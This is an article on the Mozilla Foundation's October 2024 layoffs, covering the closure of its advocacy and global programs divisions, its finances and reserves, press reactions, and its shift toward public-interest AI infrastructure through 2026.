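# The Mozilla Foundation's 2024 layoffs and the restructuring of its advocacy work

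## The Mozilla Foundation and its AI advocacy before October 2024

The Mozilla Foundation, a US charity founded in 2003, owns the company that makes the Firefox web browser. It has also long run charitable programs: public campaigns, research, grants, fellowships (fixed-term funding for a person to work on a public-interest technology project) and a yearly festival, MozFest. By 2024, most of this work concerned artificial intelligence. In October of that year, the Foundation cut about 30 percent of its staff and closed its advocacy and global programs divisions, as Engadget reported in *Mozilla Foundation cuts 30 percent of its staff*.

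### Ownership and money

Mozilla began in 1998 as an open-source project, and the name now covers several organizations. In 2024 the Foundation headed the group and owned both the Mozilla Corporation, which makes Firefox, and MZLA Technologies, which makes the Thunderbird email program. Mozilla describes the Corporation as a wholly owned taxable subsidiary dating from August 2005. Mozilla Ventures, a fund that invests in startups, joined the group in late 2022. Mozilla.ai, a lab that builds AI tools for developers, followed in early 2023 with an initial $30 million from the Foundation. Digiworld reported that the lab would be a separate entity from both the Foundation and the Corporation. According to Mozilla's wiki, a new nonprofit called Mozilla.org took over the companies and the trademarks in 2026, while remaining under the Foundation's umbrella.

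Most of the group's money comes from search engines, which pay for the traffic Firefox sends them. OMG! Ubuntu (2024) put these royalties at about $495 million in 2023, roughly three quarters of Mozilla's income. A reader of LWN, a Linux news site, quoted a line from the 2022 accounts that attributes 81 percent of revenue from customers with contracts to a single customer, presumably Google.

Little of that money reached the charitable programs. The Corporation pays the Foundation a royalty for the use of the Mozilla trademarks. Mozilla reported that the Foundation received $18.6 million in royalties from the Corporation and other Mozilla entities in 2023, equal to less than 4 percent of the search income. Donations and grants added $7.8 million. The royalty also varies with the browser's income. It rose 22 percent in 2021, to $19.8 million, and the slides for the Mozilla Foundation's *Board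 Meeting* (2022) attribute the rise to strong search revenue at the Corporation.

By early 2024 the Mozilla Foundation's programs were spending more than they took in, as planned. The figures come from *Program Board Meeting* (2024), a slide deck for directors dated 21 February 2024. Between 2017 and 2021 the programs spent about $30 million less than they earned. From 2023 the Foundation drew on its reserves to expand, hoping to break even by 2025, but fundraising grew more slowly than expected. Executives lowered the fundraising projection for 2023 to 2025 from $44.1 million to $30.4 million, pushed the break-even date to 2026 and told the board that spending had to slow. Their proposed 2024 budget set expenses of $32.6 million against income of $29.8 million. The Foundation's net assets of about $60 million could easily cover that gap for a year.

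### From internet health to trustworthy AI

Mozilla's *Foundation* wiki page, which archives the Foundation's strategy, divides it into three phases. From 2016 the theme was internet health. The Foundation's *Internet Health* page defines a healthy internet as one in which privacy, openness and inclusion are the norms. The Foundation set out to build a movement of users, technologists, researchers and activists to defend it. A 2018 evaluation concluded that the effort needed a more specific goal.

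In 2019 the Foundation chose trustworthy AI as its goal, meaning AI that respects people's agency and whose makers can be held to account. A white paper followed in December 2020, and Mozilla presented it as a blueprint for research, advocacy and grantmaking. In 2021 the Foundation narrowed its aims again, to transparency in AI systems, bias, and data stewardship (who controls data, and on what terms). It also wanted closer alliances with other social movements. The February 2024 slides count phases from 2019, so their "third phase" is a later one, the plan for 2024 onward.

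The Mozilla Foundation based this work on a theory of change, a chart of the steps from a charity's activities to its goal. The goal in the chart is a world in which consumer technology enriches people's lives. Reaching it requires agency, meaning that designers build AI with privacy, transparency and well-being in mind, and accountability, meaning that companies answer for systems that discriminate, abuse data or make people unsafe. Four changes over three to five years would lead to this goal: new norms among the people who build AI, trustworthy products on the market, consumers who demand such products, and governments that write and enforce rules. For each change, the chart lists smaller outcomes for the next one to three years.

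Mozilla's campaigns mainly aimed to influence consumer demand. People who learn how a product affects them can choose another or press its maker to change, and other civil society groups can join the campaign. Fellows contributed technical expertise and spoke publicly. Two of them, Deb Raji and Abeba Birhane, spent 2023 mapping the tools that outsiders can use to audit algorithms for failures and bias, and presented their findings to a Senate panel before publishing their report. Research supported both campaigners and regulators, who need evidence of what a system does.

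The chart is plausible, but it is hard to tell from the Foundation's own reporting whether the earlier steps led to the later ones. Most of the results that executives reported to the board for 2023 measure the early steps: press quotations, event attendance, and citations in official reports. For Raji and Birhane's work, for instance, they reported 63 press articles quoting Birhane and 19 quoting Raji. These counts are little evidence of whether any company built its AI differently. The Foundation also missed some targets for ordinary reasons, such as a lack of staff, which kept it from publishing its planned guidelines on open data sets that year.

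### The two divisions

Two divisions carried out this strategy, and a third team, strategic operations, handled finance, legal work, personnel and technology. Ashley Boyd, senior vice president for global advocacy, and J. Bob Alotta, senior vice president for global programs, headed the two divisions in April 2024, according to the German parliament's lobby register (Deutscher Bundestag, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2024).

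Press accounts of the cuts disagreed on whether fellowships, awards and MozFest belonged to global programs. Mozilla's documents are consistent that they did. The February 2024 slides give the division four standing teams:

- Insights, which published research and explained AI issues to a broad audience, including through the podcast *IRL*.
- Fellowships and Awards, which made the grants and supported the fellows.
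- MozFest.
- Institutional Partnerships, which raised money from other foundations.

Earlier wording on Mozilla's wiki also places Insights, Fellowships and Awards, and MozFest under global programs, and MozFest's speaker page *J. Bob Alotta* (2023) describes Alotta as leading the festival. The division also ran several projects across its teams, including the Data Futures Lab, which funds new ways of governing data, and the Responsible Computing Challenge, which pays universities to teach ethics to computing students. In 2023 global programs awarded more than $6.4 million to over 130 projects and supported 17 fellows. Neither division's list of activities includes Common Voice, the Foundation's collection of recorded speech in many languages, although the slides report its results.

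Boyd came to Mozilla from MomsRising, a US grassroots organization. Mozilla described the job as mobilizing millions of people for an open web. The advocacy division researched consumer technology, campaigned for changes in products and laws, and handled much of the Foundation's communication with the public. Nearly 90 percent of its budget went on core staff. The division also brought in money. Small donations reached $3.45 million in 2023, about 50 percent more than in 2022, and the division told the board that more advocacy led directly to more donations. Closing it would therefore put some income at risk.

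The foundation nonetheless spent far more on grants and fellowships than on campaigns or research. For 2022, Cause IQ, a database of US charities, lists $14.1 million for "leadership development" (fellowships and awards), $6.6 million for "movement building" (campaigns) and $1.4 million for "agenda setting" (research and publications). These categories do not exactly match the foundation's divisions. Common Voice, for example, counts as movement building.

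### Three campaigns and their results

The Foundation's buyer's guide, *Privacy Not Included*, reviewed how apps, gadgets and other connected products treat their users' data. In 2023 the guide reviewed cars. The Foundation told its board that the research had uncovered "shocking data collection practices" and that US Senator Ed Markey had cited it in letters demanding information from 14 car companies. The Australian consumer group CHOICE used the findings to put pressure on manufacturers there, and consumer organizations in Germany and Australia planned to repeat the study. The Foundation did not report to the board that any car maker had changed its practices, and using the findings to advance a US federal privacy law remained a goal for 2024.

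The advocacy team relied on volunteers to study YouTube's recommendation algorithm, whose workings outsiders cannot inspect. Mozilla's *Changing the Internet for People, with People* compares the way the team collected data and opinions from people online to the way an open-source software project collects code from its contributors. The Mozilla Foundation's announcement of its search for a new director, *As Mark Surman steps into President role, Mozilla seeks a new Executive*, credits the team with mobilizing tens of thousands of people to show how the algorithm drives misinformation.

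That campaign influenced European law, or at least the discussion of how to apply it. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, contains an article on researchers' access to platform data. The Foundation advised the European Commission and regulators in four countries on how to put the law into practice, and described this as the culmination of more than three years of pressure on Google, together with policy advocacy. A Commission report on data access cites Mozilla nine times. The report summarizes responses to a call for evidence, so the citations are good evidence that officials read Mozilla's submission but weaker evidence that they adopted it. The Foundation's history page, *This is who we are*, goes further and credits its research with meaningful changes at Tinder, TikTok and YouTube and in EU legislation, but does not specify them.

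A third campaign, unrelated to AI, shows more clearly how the division mobilized supporters. In 2023 it opposed a French plan to make browsers block websites, and 90,040 people signed its petition. About 20,000 people took part after seeing an advertisement on a new browser tab, and a quarter of those became donors. Fundraising from French supporters grew sixfold. The board slides describe the campaign's effect on policy only as "attention + pressure among policymakers".

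### Policy staff in two organizations

Mozilla also employed people to deal directly with legislators and regulators. The February 2024 slides mention policy teams in both the Corporation and the Foundation, working jointly on AI. The Foundation did little direct lobbying, at least in Germany, where the Bundestag's lobby register lists one lobbyist, Maximilian Gahntz, and puts staff time for 2023 at 0.05 of a full-time post. The Foundation also had an advocacy lead in Brussels, Claire Pershan, whose role, according to a CPDP conference biography, was to connect the Foundation's community to policy discussions on data and privacy.

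The global public policy team was separate from the advocacy division and had a new head in 2024, Linda Griffin. It most likely belonged to the Mozilla Corporation, though the evidence is indirect. In a May 2024 post for the Mozilla Foundation, its president, Mark Surman, listed Griffin among the leaders he would support but did not name Griffin's employer. US disclosures collected in ProPublica's *Lobbying by Mozilla Corporation* show that an outside firm lobbied for the Corporation on privacy and competition bills. A later Mozilla job advertisement describes the policy team as part of the Corporation's work. If that was also true in 2024, closing the Foundation's advocacy division would have left the policy team in place.

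### Nabiha Syed's appointment

Surman had been both president and executive director of the Foundation. In August 2023 Mozilla began looking for a new executive director so that Surman could work full time on the growth of the whole group. On 15 May 2024 the Mozilla Foundation (2024) announced that it had chosen Nabiha Syed, a media lawyer and the chief executive of The Markup, a publication that investigates technology. From 1 July, Syed would lead more than 100 full-time staff, oversee programs worth $30 million a year, and be responsible for philanthropy, advocacy and charitable fundraising. Syed (2024) explained the move by arguing that technology could still either liberate people or shackle them, and that the public could influence the outcome if it acted now.

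Surman's post set out three initial tasks for Syed, all under the heading of trustworthy AI: joining other public-interest groups in changing the narrative on AI; supporting research, tools and data sets that are open source or led by communities, both by making them and by paying for them; and bringing together people around the world who want to build technology responsibly.

These tasks closely follow the three priorities that executives had presented to the board in February, before Syed's appointment. The February slides use the car study to illustrate the priority on working with civil society, so the mandate had room for the advocacy division's kind of research, although none of the three tasks mentions campaigns against companies. Staff had reason to expect continuity. In a 2023 survey, 84 percent of them agreed that the Foundation was in a position to succeed over the next three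 years, and the May announcement described a time of growth in which Mozilla was "rapidly expanding" its investment in grantmaking, campaigning and research on trustworthy AI. However, the budget that executives had proposed in February cut the programs' spending by $1.9 million from the 2023 forecast.

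## The October 2024 cuts, the reasons given and the reaction

On 30 October 2024, the Mozilla Foundation's new executive director, Nabiha Syed, announced the layoffs in an email to all staff. Syed wrote that the advocacy and global programs divisions were "no longer part of our structure" (quoted from TechCrunch in Darmody, 2024, *Mozilla Foundation lays off 30pc of staff in division restructure*). TechCrunch's Zack Whittaker was the first to report the layoffs, on 5 November. Brandon Borrman, Mozilla's vice president of communications, confirmed them to TechCrunch, Engadget and other outlets.

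### The reasons given

Syed's email described "a relentless onslaught of change" in technology and the wider world, at a time when "the idea of putting people before profit feels increasingly radical". Slashdot's *Mozilla Foundation Lays Off 30% Staff, Drops Advocacy Division* (2024) reproduced these passages. Syed wrote that such a time required "laser focus", which sometimes meant "saying goodbye to the excellent work that has gotten us this far" because that work would not carry the Foundation to its next goals. Borrman said in a first statement that the Foundation was reorganizing to "increase agility and impact", which meant ending some of its past work and cutting the jobs attached to it.

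Syed did not claim that the closed divisions had performed badly. Eight months earlier, slides for the Mozilla Foundation's board had described advocacy as "central to the Mozilla Story" and corporate campaigns on privacy and transparency, which Mozilla had helped pioneer in 2017, as now common. The advocacy team took the spread of these campaigns as proof of its leadership, but it could equally support Syed's argument, since Mozilla adds less by running such campaigns once many other groups run them too. Neither Syed nor Borrman made that case in public or explained why this work would not serve the next stage.

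The timing suggests a planned review more than an emergency. On its 2024 calendar, the board set aside September for a review of the programs with the new executive director and December for the 2025 budget, and the layoffs fell between the two. The directors' discussions are not public, and the wiki page where Mozilla posts copies of board presentations lists none from March through December 2024.

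### How many people lost their jobs

Borrman put the cuts at about 30 percent of the current team and declined to give a number. Several outlets estimated 36 people, which is 30 percent of a staff of 120, but the staff figure did not come from Mozilla's statements. SiliconANGLE's *Mozilla's open internet advocacy efforts falter* (2024) credits it to The Register, while Beschizza (2024), in *Mozilla Foundation lays off 30% of staff, winds up advocacy division*, credits "close to 120" to TechCrunch. A staff of 120 is plausible because the Foundation said in May that it had more than 100 full-time staff. A reasonable estimate of the cuts is therefore between 30 and 36 people.

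The Foundation's tax returns give a much lower headcount. Intellispect, a website that reproduces data from the public Form 990 returns US charities file every year, lists 66 employees for 2023. The Libre News, an open-source news site, applied the 30 percent cut to that number and concluded that about 20 people had lost their jobs.

The Form 990 headcount of 66 is almost certainly too low. It comes from US wage statements, so it leaves out people abroad whom another company employs on the charity's behalf. In 2023 the Foundation paid $1.7 million to a firm called Mauve Corporate Systems for "contract employees". At typical Foundation salaries, that would pay for perhaps 10 to 15 people, which explains only part of the difference between 66 and 120. But a real fall to 66 is hard to believe, because Mozilla counted 80 Foundation employees in its 2016 report and the Foundation's yearly expenses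 have nearly doubled since then.

### Closing a division and ending an activity

TechCrunch and Slashdot correctly reported in their headlines that the Foundation had dropped its advocacy division. Others reported that the advocacy work itself had ended. TechRadar did so in its headline, *Mozilla Foundation lays off 30% of staff, ends advocacy work*, although the article also carried Borrman's denial. Quinn wrote in *Mozilla Foundation Axes Staff, Halting Advocacy Efforts* that the Foundation had told its remaining staff it would no longer take part in advocacy. The published passages of Syed's email contain no such announcement.

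Borrman objected to this reading on the day the news broke. In an additional comment to Engadget, Borrman called advocacy "still a central tenet" of the Foundation's work and wrote that the Foundation was revisiting its approach. SiliconANGLE quoted a more direct version: "We're revisiting how we pursue that work, not stopping it." According to The Libre News, Borrman also said that advocacy would be "embedded in all the other functional areas".

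The headlines were accurate, but Borrman's claim could also be true, because a charity can close the team that runs its campaigns and give the campaigns to other teams. The size of the cuts suggests that something like this happened. Syed closed two of the Foundation's three main program teams, yet about 70 percent of the staff kept their jobs. Unless the third team, strategic operations, employed most of the Foundation's staff, many people from the closed teams must have moved to other parts of the organization. In December, when Mozilla published its annual report, Syed wrote an article on the Foundation's plans. The Libre News lists "community and campaigns" among the article's main points.

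Still, Borrman's assurance was weak evidence that the campaigns would continue. Borrman had also said the Foundation was "ending some of the work we have historically pursued", without naming the work. The published statements did not commit the Foundation to any particular campaign, budget or number of advocacy staff. The advocacy division had spent nearly all its money on its own staff, so its capacity to campaign depended on how many of them stayed. OMG! Ubuntu (2024) wrote, "Spin or sincerity? Never easy to tell", and in November 2024 outsiders had no way to know which it was.

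### The Foundation's income and spending

Neither Syed nor Borrman cited a shortage of money in the statements that news outlets published. In *Financing an Open Internet*, in the annual report, Mozilla's finance chief, Eric Muhlheim, and its chief operating officer, Angela Plohman, described the Foundation's financial outlook under Syed as "strong", with donations from the public growing and a new strategy under way.

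The tax returns show a less comfortable position. In 2024 the Foundation took in $37.2 million and spent $41.2 million, a deficit of $4.0 million. In 2023 it had taken in $64.7 million and spent $39.8 million, a surplus of $24.8 million. The table gives the figures, in millions of dollars, from ProPublica's *Mozilla Foundation*, a page that collects the Foundation's returns. "Program revenue" is mostly royalties that other Mozilla companies pay for the trademarks.

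| Year | Program revenue | Donations and grants | Investment income | Total revenue | Expenses | Surplus or deficit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 16.5 | 9.6 | 0.5 | 26.5 | 18.2 | +8.4 |
| 2021 | 20.2 | 9.9 | 0.5 | 30.7 | 23.3 | +7.3 |
| 2022 | 19.8 | 9.1 | 20.9 | 49.7 | 30.3 | +19.5 |
| 2023 | 19.3 | 7.8 | 37.6 | 64.7 | 39.8 | +24.8 |
| 2024 | 23.9 | 6.5 | 6.8 | 37.2 | 41.2 | −4.0 |

The Foundation's total revenue fell by $27.5 million between 2023 and 2024 because of a $30.7 million drop in investment income, not a collapse in its usual income. The Libre News found that most of the 2023 investment income was dividends from the Mozilla Corporation, which the Foundation owns. These dividends move money within Mozilla, and the Foundation can vary their size from year to year.

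Much of the 2023 dividend probably never became available for charitable work. The return for that year records transfers of $24 million and $10 million between the Foundation and two young subsidiaries, Mozilla Ventures and Mozilla.ai. The Foundation more likely sent this money than received it, since Mozilla was the only investor in the Ventures fund and Mozilla.ai had no revenue yet, although The Libre News took the transfers as payments to the Foundation. Together, the two sums come close to the year's total investment income. If the Foundation passed the dividends on as investments in its subsidiaries, the money would count as income in the return but not as an expense, which would explain the large surplus.

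Between 2020 and 2024, the Foundation's expenses more than doubled, while its royalties and donations together grew by about 17 percent. Those two sources exceeded expenses by almost $8 million in 2020 but fell short by almost $11 million in 2024, and the Foundation covered the difference from investment income and reserves. Executives had planned some of this shortfall, expecting fundraising to catch up.

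The February budget was based on raising $10.3 million from donors and grantmakers in 2024, up from about $8 million the year before, but the return shows $6.5 million. Higher royalties made up for the shortfall, keeping combined income from the two sources close to plan. However, the plan to break even depended on growth in fundraising income, which was shrinking. Muhlheim and Plohman could still have been right that gifts from the public were growing, if grants from institutions fell by more.

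The cuts were about the right size to close the deficit. A critic who posts online as BohwaZ estimated that they would save the Foundation around $5 million a year. That seems reasonable, because 30 percent of the wages in the 2024 return is $4.4 million before benefits and payroll taxes. The savings would barely show in the 2024 accounts, because the layoffs came two months before the end of the year. The match between the savings and the deficit makes "focus" look like an incomplete explanation, particularly as executives had told the board in February that spending had to slow, though the match does not prove that money was the motive.

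### What the money went on

The Foundation spent $39.8 million in 2023, including $26 million on its three program areas, according to Muhlheim and Plohman. Fellowships and grants received $17.2 million, campaigns and MozFest $6.2 million, and research $2.6 million. Compared with the 2022 figures in Cause IQ's *Program areas at Mozilla Foundation*, spending on fellowships and grants rose by about $3 million and research nearly doubled, while the category that contains campaigns shrank slightly.

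Costs outside the program areas grew faster than program costs, rising from about $8.3 million in 2022 to $13.8 million in 2023. This increase accounted for more than half of the total growth in expenses. Likely causes, based on the February slides, include the Foundation's fundraising expansion, a new pay scheme and the services it was providing to other Mozilla organizations. Its executive compensation, as listed by ProPublica, doubled from $1.6 million to $3.3 million over the same period and stayed at that level in 2024.

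For 2024, BohwaZ highlighted almost $11 million in the return for "advocating for 'trustworthy AI'". This is not necessarily the advocacy division's budget, because trustworthy AI was the common theme of the Foundation's grants, fellowships, research and campaigns, and the amount could include any of them.

### The group's reserves

The Foundation held $117.5 million in net assets at the end of 2024, almost the same as a year earlier. It could not have spent all of that on salaries. At the end of 2023, about $67 million of its assets was in savings and publicly traded securities. Much of the rest was in less liquid investments, and donors had restricted the use of $8.7 million.

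The Mozilla group as a whole is far richer than the Foundation alone. The consolidated accounts for 2023, which combine the Foundation with the companies it owns, show total assets of about $1.5 billion, including around $1 billion in marketable investments, according to The Libre News. In *State of Mozilla 2025*, Mozilla reported about $1.4 billion in reserves and no debt. The Foundation's own assets are only $123 million, so its subsidiaries hold most of this money.

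But the Foundation owns those subsidiaries and can draw on their money, as the 2023 dividends show. An extra $5 million a year would have been less than half a percent of the group's reserves. Mozilla could therefore have afforded to keep the two divisions, and closing them was a decision about how much of the group's money to spend on charitable work, and on what kind.

Mozilla had reasons to keep its reserves. Muhlheim and Plohman reported that the Corporation's revenue fell in 2023 as search royalties and advertising income declined, while its costs rose. They also mentioned a potential loss of Firefox revenue. The US Department of Justice had asked a court to bar Google from making the kind of search deal that provides most of Mozilla's income. A board that expected this income to shrink might well cut spending early, even with $1 billion in reserves. This may have been a motive, but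 neither Syed nor Borrman gave it as the reason for the layoffs.

### The earlier layoffs at the Corporation

Several reports connected the Foundation's cuts with an earlier round in February 2024, when the Mozilla Corporation laid off about 60 people, roughly 5 percent of its workforce. Mitchell Baker had stepped down as the Corporation's chief executive shortly before. The Corporation closed Mozilla Social, its server on the Mastodon social network, and Hubs, its virtual reality project, and scaled back other products to concentrate on Firefox and AI. Muhlheim and Plohman attributed the restructuring to the drop in the Corporation's earnings, an openly commercial reason, unlike those Syed gave in October.

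Notebookcheck's *Mozilla Foundation fires 30% of its staff, shuts down advocacy division* called the October cuts the second round of 2024 for "the company", although the Corporation made the February cuts and the Foundation made the October ones. SiliconANGLE introduced the Foundation as the developer of Firefox, and its headline could suggest that the browser's maker had lost 30 percent of its staff. The reported percentages imply that about 1,200 people worked at the Corporation before February and 120 at the Foundation before October. On those numbers, the Foundation's layoffs affected about 3 percent of the two organizations' combined staff. Nobody reported any cuts to the Firefox team in October.

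OMG! Ubuntu made a smaller error by attributing the whole reduction to the advocacy division, and BohwaZ repeated it a year later. Syed also closed global programs, which spent more than advocacy.

### Reactions in the press and among users

Business and technology sites mostly treated the layoffs as a sign of financial weakness. Rob Enderle, an analyst interviewed by SiliconANGLE, blamed Mozilla's dependence on Google, which pays to be the default search engine in Firefox while competing with it through Chrome. Enderle thought the cuts would help Mozilla survive longer but that it would probably have to shut down unless it found new income. Mozilla does depend on Google, but the layoffs do little to change that, because the Foundation's campaigns did not cause the dependence and a saving of $5 million is less than 1 percent of the group's 2023 revenue of $653 million.

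The open-source press worried more about what the web would lose. It's FOSS asked, "When Will The Layoffs Stop Mozilla?" OMG! Ubuntu called the cuts a blow to the most important part of Mozilla, the part that argues for open standards and teaches people why they matter. It also said that a nonprofit that cannot fund its public work becomes less visible and then attracts even less funding. The advocacy division had likewise told the board that more campaigning brought in more donations. The fall in donations in 2024 doesn't show whether this is true, because the division was running for most of that year.

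Some Firefox users had long wanted Mozilla to spend its money on the browser instead of on campaigns, but the cuts did not bring that about. The Corporation pays for Firefox out of its own revenue and, as The Libre News pointed out, receives almost nothing from donations. Mozilla did not announce any transfer of the Foundation's savings to browser development. On Slashdot, one of the first commenters picked up Syed's remark that putting people before profit felt increasingly radical, and joked that somebody had "said the quiet part out loud". Syed had meant the remark as a criticism of the technology industry, but it was easy to turn against Mozilla when it appeared alongside news of layoffs.

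Mozilla's rebrand soon afterwards drew similar comments. TechPowerUp's *Mozilla Rebrands, Reaffirms its Mission To Protect Open Web* suggested that Mozilla was trying to remind people that its work for an open internet went beyond the advocacy team it had just laid off. The campaign's slogan was "Reclaim the internet", which the now-closed advocacy division had been using in its fundraising since November 2023. The division had told the board that the phrase perfectly captured its mission of mass mobilization.

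Criticism of the Foundation's leaders resumed after it filed its 2024 return in November 2025. BohwaZ divided the Foundation's $117 million in assets by the estimated saving of $5 million and concluded that it could have paid the dismissed workers for 23 years. BohwaZ described the cuts as "making the workers pay for execs errors". This calculation ignores the deficit that the Foundation would also have had to cover, and it treats investments in subsidiaries as cash. Dividing only the $67 million in savings and traded securities that the Foundation held at the end of 2023 by the same $5 million gives about 13 years. Even by this stricter measure, the Foundation was in no danger of running out of money when it made the cuts.

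## AI campaigns and policy work after the cuts

On 15 November 2024, ten days after the layoffs became public, Nabiha Syed published a post titled "Open Tech Advocacy for a New Era" on the Mozilla Foundation's blog. Syed wrote that "vociferous and bold advocacy" had been a constant at Mozilla and would remain so. Syed mentioned the Foundation's reorganization only in passing, as one of several changes in circumstances, and did not mention that the advocacy division had closed.

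Syed asked readers three questions in a post on the Mozilla Foundation's website. The first was where the Foundation could make the most difference, and whether the field most needed research, organizing or communications. The second was how criticism of existing technology could help in building better alternatives. The third was what "building in public" would mean for advocacy, and how a campaign could be open to participation and still be effective. Syed wrote that the Foundation had "very strong opinions" and early answers, but did not share them. The first question suggests that executives had closed the division before deciding what would replace it.

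Syed also promised a listening tour with the Foundation's allies, opened a forum on the MozFest Discord server and invited emails. The Foundation does not appear to have published what it heard. In June 2026 its *Blog* page still led with Syed's post, and the newest entry dated from 5 December 2024. The closest thing to a result is Syed's letter of 5 August 2025, which presented a "renewed vision". According to a summary in the Foundation's *Press Center*, the letter committed the Foundation to community-led data infrastructure, technology education, and "convenings and storytelling". The summary mentions neither the tour nor campaigns aimed at companies. The Foundation was still asking for ideas in 2025, when it promised "advocacy crowdsourced by people who care about the internet" on its *People-powered action* page.

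### Surman's defence and the 2025 strategy

In February 2025 Mozilla's president, Mark Surman, answered a question about the layoffs for Tech Brew's *Mozilla president discusses the future of open-source AI and advocacy under Trump*. He wrote in an email that "this restructuring hasn't affected Mozilla's mission at all", which the reporter took to mean that its advocacy goals had not changed. In the same interview, Surman described Mozilla as a browser company and "an advocacy organization at its heart" that now had to hire AI specialists, invest in startups and try out AI in Firefox.

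Four months later, Mozilla (2025) set out a portfolio strategy for all its organizations for 2026 to 2028, with three parts: open-source AI for developers, consumer products that use AI, and public-interest AI. The Foundation is mainly responsible for the last, which covers technology that serves the public but that companies have little reason to build. Mozilla credited the Foundation with being a credible voice on trustworthy AI since 2019, but wrote that much of this work and investment had "focused on the downsides and risks of technology", and that resources should shift to building AI that serves more people. It named three existing programs, none of them a campaign, as still critical: the Common Voice speech collection, the Responsible Computing Challenge and the AI fellowships.

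Mozilla also argued in the strategy that AI needs institutions like Wikipedia and Linux to look after shared data, models and browser technology. It wrote that the Foundation could lead this effort "but is viewed as advocacy, not tech-focused", so it planned to reposition the Foundation as a "public interest AI infrastructure steward", starting with the Mozilla Data Collective, a platform for sharing data sets.

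Surman's statement is consistent with the strategy, because he was talking about Mozilla's purpose and the strategy changes how Mozilla pursues it. Both commit Mozilla to an open internet and to open-source AI. But the strategy moves money away from investigating and criticizing companies, and anyone who read in February that the advocacy goals were unchanged could reasonably have expected the Foundation to continue that work on much the same scale.

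The strategy is harder to reconcile with Syed's post. Syed had defended a "dual approach" in which criticism helps make better technology possible, and had listed the car study and the research on elections among the work that shaped its field. Seven months later, Mozilla concluded that this kind of work had taken too large a share of its resources. There is a case for the change, because few of the groups that campaign against technology companies could afford to build public AI infrastructure. But the two kinds of work are poor substitutes for each other, since an open collection of speech recordings, for example, does not help drivers find out what data their cars collect about them.

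The strategy gives a clearer reason for closing the advocacy division than Syed or Borrman gave in 2024. It is only indirect evidence of their motives, because it is dated seven months after the layoffs became public and does not discuss the layoffs. The change of direction probably began earlier, though, since Mozilla traced the wider transformation to mid-2021 and described 2024 and 2025 as the years for bringing in new leaders and building a new structure.

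Mozilla's targets for 2028 also give campaigns little weight. Every operating organization should have at least one flagship AI product or service that advances Mozilla's principles, up from 40 percent in 2025. Non-search revenue should grow by 20 percent a year, and the community of developers, fellows and supporters by 10 percent. There is no target for new laws or for changes in other companies' behavior, such as a car maker collecting less data, although both were central to the Foundation's earlier theory of change.

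Surman presented the strategy publicly later in 2025 in a Mozilla blog post, *Rewiring Mozilla*. He left out the remark about downsides and risks but still criticized the industry, writing that AI was "filling the internet with slop" and concentrating power in a few hands. His proposed remedy was almost entirely to build alternatives, with help from a "rebel alliance" of people, communities and companies.

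### Who does the advocacy now

Mozilla's wiki, in a version updated in 2025, lists six teams at the Foundation. None has "advocacy" in its name:

- The executive director's office, under Syed, handles planning, grantmaking and education.
- Strategic operations covers finance, technology, personnel and legal work.
- Strategic communications includes marketing and editorial work.
- Development, the fundraising team, includes a group called Mobilization.
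- Community runs MozFest.
- Imagination and strategic growth, under Ziyaad Bhorat, contains Creative Futures and a group called Counterstructures.

This fits Borrman's claim that advocacy would continue inside other teams, but the wiki does not assign it to any of them. Mobilization most likely handles petitions. Placing Mobilization under fundraising makes some sense, because the old advocacy division had found that people who sign petitions often become donors, but the Foundation may then choose petitions more for the donations they bring in than for their effect on policy. Editorial work covers the Foundation's new magazine, and Bhorat has spoken for its latest poster campaign. The wiki does not explain what Counterstructures does.

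As of July 2026, no senior executive at the Foundation has advocacy as a main job. The leadership page lists four vice presidents, for development, finance, community, and imagination and strategic growth. Only one of them, Bhorat, has a job description that mentions policy, and only in general terms ("operates across culture, policy, and markets"). Bhorat also leads the fellowships and Creative Futures, which the Foundation calls its "cultural R&D portfolio". Before the cuts, a senior vice president, Ashley Boyd, led advocacy full time.

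### What happened to the earlier campaigns

The privacy guide *Privacy Not Included* is the clearest case of a campaign that ended. *Mozilla's "Privacy Not Included" has sunsetted*, a post on the Privacy Guides forum, reported that Mozilla had closed the site on 11 August 2026, and the post linked to a notice on the Foundation's website. The old pages were soon empty. According to the post, Mozilla directed readers to the Wayback Machine, an independent web archive, for the old reviews.

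In October 2025, ten months before the site closed, the Foundation relaunched its privacy reviews in its new magazine, beginning with the messaging services WhatsApp, iMessage and Signal. The closure removed the large, searchable index, which let shoppers look up a product and sort the list from most to least "creepy". Forum members missed this most. One suspected that the site had closed because companies complained, and another because few people visited it, but neither offered evidence. A third wrote that the guide "had been stagnant for a long time".

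Research on online platforms continued, at least in partnership with other organizations. On 3 October 2025 the Foundation, the German research group AlgorithmWatch and other European researchers asked YouTube, Meta, TikTok, LinkedIn and X each to share the 1,000 most-viewed public posts on its platforms in every EU country. EFCSN (2025), a network of European fact-checking organizations, joined the request and cited Article 40(12) of the Digital Services Act as the legal basis. That provision requires very large platforms to give researchers access to publicly available data without undue delay so that they can study risks to society.

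All five companies refused, though TikTok first said it would consider the request. The Foundation and its partners then launched a petition, *Tell YouTube, TikTok, Meta, LinkedIn and X*. They argued that researchers need to know which posts the platforms' algorithms amplify most to judge those algorithms and to spot election interference, health scams and trends that harm children. Researchers could learn a lot from a short list, because a few posts account for most viewing. In a random sample of YouTube videos, 4 percent drew 94 percent of the views.

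This campaign closely resembles the advocacy division's work on YouTube and on access to data. It also continues the argument of the Mozilla Foundation's earlier *Open Letter To Meta*, which asked the company to keep CrowdTangle, a tool that showed researchers which posts were spreading on Facebook and Instagram. AlgorithmWatch and the research group AI Forensics signed that letter and backed the new petition, so the Foundation kept at least some of its partners after the layoffs. The 2025 demand was more precise than the letter's and invoked a binding law. However, it has not produced any data, and the petition does not show how much of the work the Foundation's own staff did.

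The older petitions are harder to assess because they are listed without dates. In July 2026 the Mozilla Foundation's *Campaigns* page still had eight petitions and open letters. One calls on car companies to stop their "huge data collection programs". Others concern the dating app Bumble, TikTok Lite (a slimmed-down version of TikTok) and the encryption of Apple's iCloud storage in the UK. The iCloud petition almost certainly came after the layoffs, because the British government's demand for access became public only in February 2025.

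A campaign can be on the list even if no one at the Foundation is still working on it. The list includes a petition asking Meta not to close CrowdTangle, which Meta closed in August 2024, and omits the newer petition on most-viewed posts. The Foundation seems to have stopped maintaining the page without formally ending the campaigns on it.

Three of the eight items concern AI directly. One is a general appeal for support for trustworthy AI. Another is an open letter urging the White House not to let the government use untested AI on the public. The third is a petition calling on OpenAI, Google and Microsoft to be transparent about their AI training data. The petition probably predates the cuts or grew out of earlier work. Its banner refers to Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages used in AI training, and Syed's November 2024 post listed research on the data behind large language models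 among the Foundation's past achievements.

### A magazine and a poster campaign

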